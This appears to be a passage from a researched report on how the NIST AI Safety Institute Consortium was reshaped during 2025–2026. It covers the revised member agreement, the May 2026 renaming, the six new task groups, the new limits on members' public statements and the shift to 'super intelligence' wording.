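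Kelly's successors presumably inherited whatever influence she had over the consortium. NIST still listed the consortium's members among CAISI's partnerships in its March 2026 slides, so the two bodies remained connected. But there is no public example of Stosz, Burns, Fall or Raman making a decision about the consortium.

### A long silence

NIST planned to reopen the consortium to applicants in 2025 but did not. It updated its answers to applicants' questions on 5 June 2025, the month the institute was renamed, but kept the consortium's name and accepted no new letters of interest. On 19 December 2025 it created the page where organisations now apply, so it was probably preparing to reopen the consortium by then.

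The White House started using a new name for the consortium ten months before NIST adopted it. *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's July 2025 list of more than 90 recommended policies, called for NIST to convene "the NIST AI Consortium" to develop a new measurement science for AI.

In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a revised version of the consortium's agreement with members. Genevieve Smith (2025), summarising the report in Tech Policy Press, wrote that NIST now directed them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST had also removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it expected of members. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

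Biometric Update wrote that the revised agreement went to consortium members in early March. Its account and Smith's both seem to rest on Wired's, so neither confirms it independently, and NIST does not appear to have published the agreement's text. Smith described a change to a list of skills, while Biometric Update described an instruction to scientists to remove the terms from their objectives, which would have interfered much more with their research.

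Some other evidence supports the report. In April, Emma Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners. NIST's list of skills also changed in roughly the way Wired described. In 2023, NIST asked for expertise in responsible AI, how people and AI work together, and socio-technical methods, which study a technology together with the people and institutions around it. The list NIST gave applicants in October 2026 drops all three, along with red-teaming. But NIST could have made these cuts in 2026, so they don't prove that the March 2025 agreement included them. NIST probably did send out a revised agreement, but its exact terms are uncertain.

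The administration's reason for such a change is clear from Trump's executive order of January 2025, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST is part of the executive branch. Smith called the change short-sighted and argued that bias in AI is a matter of science, not ideology. Researchers can test whether a model favours one political party and whether it rejects qualified job applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. NIST could include both kinds of test in an agreement, so concern about political slant does not explain why it would drop fairness.

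There is little evidence of joint work during these months. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the May 2026 announcement as the first news of the consortium in some time and said NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That slightly understates what NIST disclosed in 2024, when it at least described the subjects of the members' December meeting, but it is fair for the period from February 2025 onwards.

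NIST's March 2026 slides contain only hints about what became of the consortium. They put the number of organisations under its agreement at more than 290 and list the benefits of such research agreements, including access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. But the same entry covers the institute's agreements with METR, RAND, Scale AI and others, so the consortium may not have provided any of these benefits.

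The slides also describe a pilot project on "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that NIST prepares with outside help before a standards body takes over. NIST had published two outlines for public comment, one on testing AI systems and the other on documenting datasets and models. Both subjects later went to consortium task groups. But anyone could comment on the outlines, so they don't show that the consortium was meeting.

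NIST's descriptions of the consortium's activity are hard to reconcile. In the official notice of May 2026, NIST (2026) called the consortium's research "ongoing". Two months later, it told members that it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that most of the work had stopped or slowed, even if a few groups carried on.

### The renaming of May 2026

When NIST announced the new name, its deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the agency wanted to expand its measurement work "to encourage more extraordinary AI technological innovations". Burkhardt, who had been acting NIST director a year earlier, is the only official quoted in the announcement, but he was speaking for the agency, and nothing suggests that he ran the consortium.

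NIST said the new name reflected broader goals. The consortium would focus on AI measurement, innovation and adoption by organisations. It would also help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote American AI products. NIST cited a 2020 law on AI research, Trump's January 2025 order, the Action Plan and its own strategy for American technology leadership.

The official statement of purpose comes almost word for word from the Action Plan. Members are to help find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" that promote the development and use of AI. In practice, this would mean reliable tests that people can run on many systems and whose results they can compare.

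There is a decent case for this. A hospital that cannot tell whether a diagnostic system works has good reason not to buy it, so better tests could help useful AI spread while exposing bad products. The objection is that safety is no longer the aim. FedScoop described the change as part of a trend away from safety, and The National (2026) mentioned it alongside the 2024 Republican platform, which had promised to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI innovation". A consortium meant to promote AI might also be less eager to look for results that would discourage people from using it.

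The six new task groups give a better idea of how much safety work remains than the name does.

| Task group | What it is to do | Earlier work on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft | Help draft standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | NIST had published an outline by March 2026 |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Help build a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts | Supports NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, which began in 2024 |
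| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluating AI | Overlaps with the old capability evaluations group |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Look for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Overlaps with the old groups on generative AI risk and security |
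| AI Documentation Cards | Write templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | NIST had published an outline on datasets and models by March 2026 |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Share ways to evaluate AI where it bears on chemical and biological security | Restarts a task group from the earlier consortium |

Several of these groups would have fitted easily into the consortium of 2024. One of them, BENGAL, works on misinformation, even though the Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. But BENGAL has a narrower purpose than the old groups. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis.

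Synthetic content and red-teaming no longer have their own groups, but NIST has not necessarily abandoned them. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists authenticating digital content among the areas the consortium may cover, along with health care, energy, agriculture, forensic science and secure data centres.

The notice also allows separate research groups on national security, according to PolicyRisk. NIST alone would decide who could join them, and would set the requirements for classified work later. The original agreement excluded model tests that might raise national security concerns. The change could bring the members NIST chooses closer to some of the government's most sensitive work on AI.

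### What members had to accept

NIST wrote in the official notice that it "may" ask existing members to sign the amendment, but said in the press release that they must.

In public, members may use a short text that gives their name and the consortium's purpose, with a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or endorse any product. NIST warned that it would take "appropriate action" if members went beyond this text. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST a draft for clearance before publishing an opinion article or another outside piece.

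The rule restricts much more than companies' use of membership as an advertisement, which NIST understandably wants to prevent. An announcement like the University of Pennsylvania's, which named Danaë Metaxa as its representative, would now go beyond the approved text. NIST's internal records, however, should be thorough, because every individual who contributes, even informally, must be named in their organisation's agreement.

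The consortium's public description has changed in the same direction. In June 2025, NIST still promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The October 2026 application page omits those words but keeps the rest of the sentence, about a hub where interested parties could work together. NIST now promises the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

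It is difficult to check whether work resumed in August 2026 as planned, and NIST does not appear to have published any account of a meeting or a finding since the renaming. It was still running the consortium that autumn, since it updated the membership list and the application page on 20 October. According to MeriTalk, NIST planned to review applications about twice a year, starting in June.

The application page names one NIST employee, Rachel Trello, as the contact for comments on how long the form takes to fill in. It does not identify her as the consortium's manager.

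### How "AI" became "super intelligence"

In May 2026, NIST described the consortium's subject as AI. By October, NIST was using the application page to invite members to help promote "the development of super intelligence (SI)". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field, so this sounds like a major change of mission.

It was more likely a change of vocabulary across the government. On 30 September 2026, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. NIST edited its main AI page the same day. The page dates from 2017 but is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence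 Force"* (2026) reported in early October. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, uses the same label on its page *Super Intelligence*.

The wording of NIST's pages supports this explanation. CAISSI's job is to help industry test "commercial SI systems", which is the job CAISI had in June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". On the consortium's page, members can now offer expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Explainability", but the application form still has a question about their "AI expertise", and the group is still called the NIST AI Consortium. NIST seems to have replaced one term with the other and missed a few instances. No order requiring the new wording appears to be public, but several agencies use the same term, which suggests that the decision came from above NIST.

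### Whether it is the same consortium

The legal case for continuity is strong. In the official notice, NIST called the change a "retitling". The original members' agreements remained in force, with amendments, and NIST dates the start of the consortium's work to January 2024. NIST also restarted the chemical and biological group instead of founding a new one.

The case against treating it as the same consortium is that NIST replaced the five working groups with six task groups, made promoting AI part of the purpose, allowed for separate national security research and restricted members' public statements. NIST's estimates of how much of the earlier work would continue vary, from "some" in its May press release to "much" in its July answers to members.

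The consortium is probably best described as an old one with a largely new programme. The work still includes testing AI for dangerous capabilities and other faults, but members no longer do it under a shared commitment to "safe and trustworthy AI", the phrase NIST used when it recruited them in 2023.

Because the consortium continued legally, Roberts, Taylor or both could still formally be Consortium Managers if the amendment left the original managers in place. NIST published the template for the first agreement but now offers the current one only to qualifying applicants.
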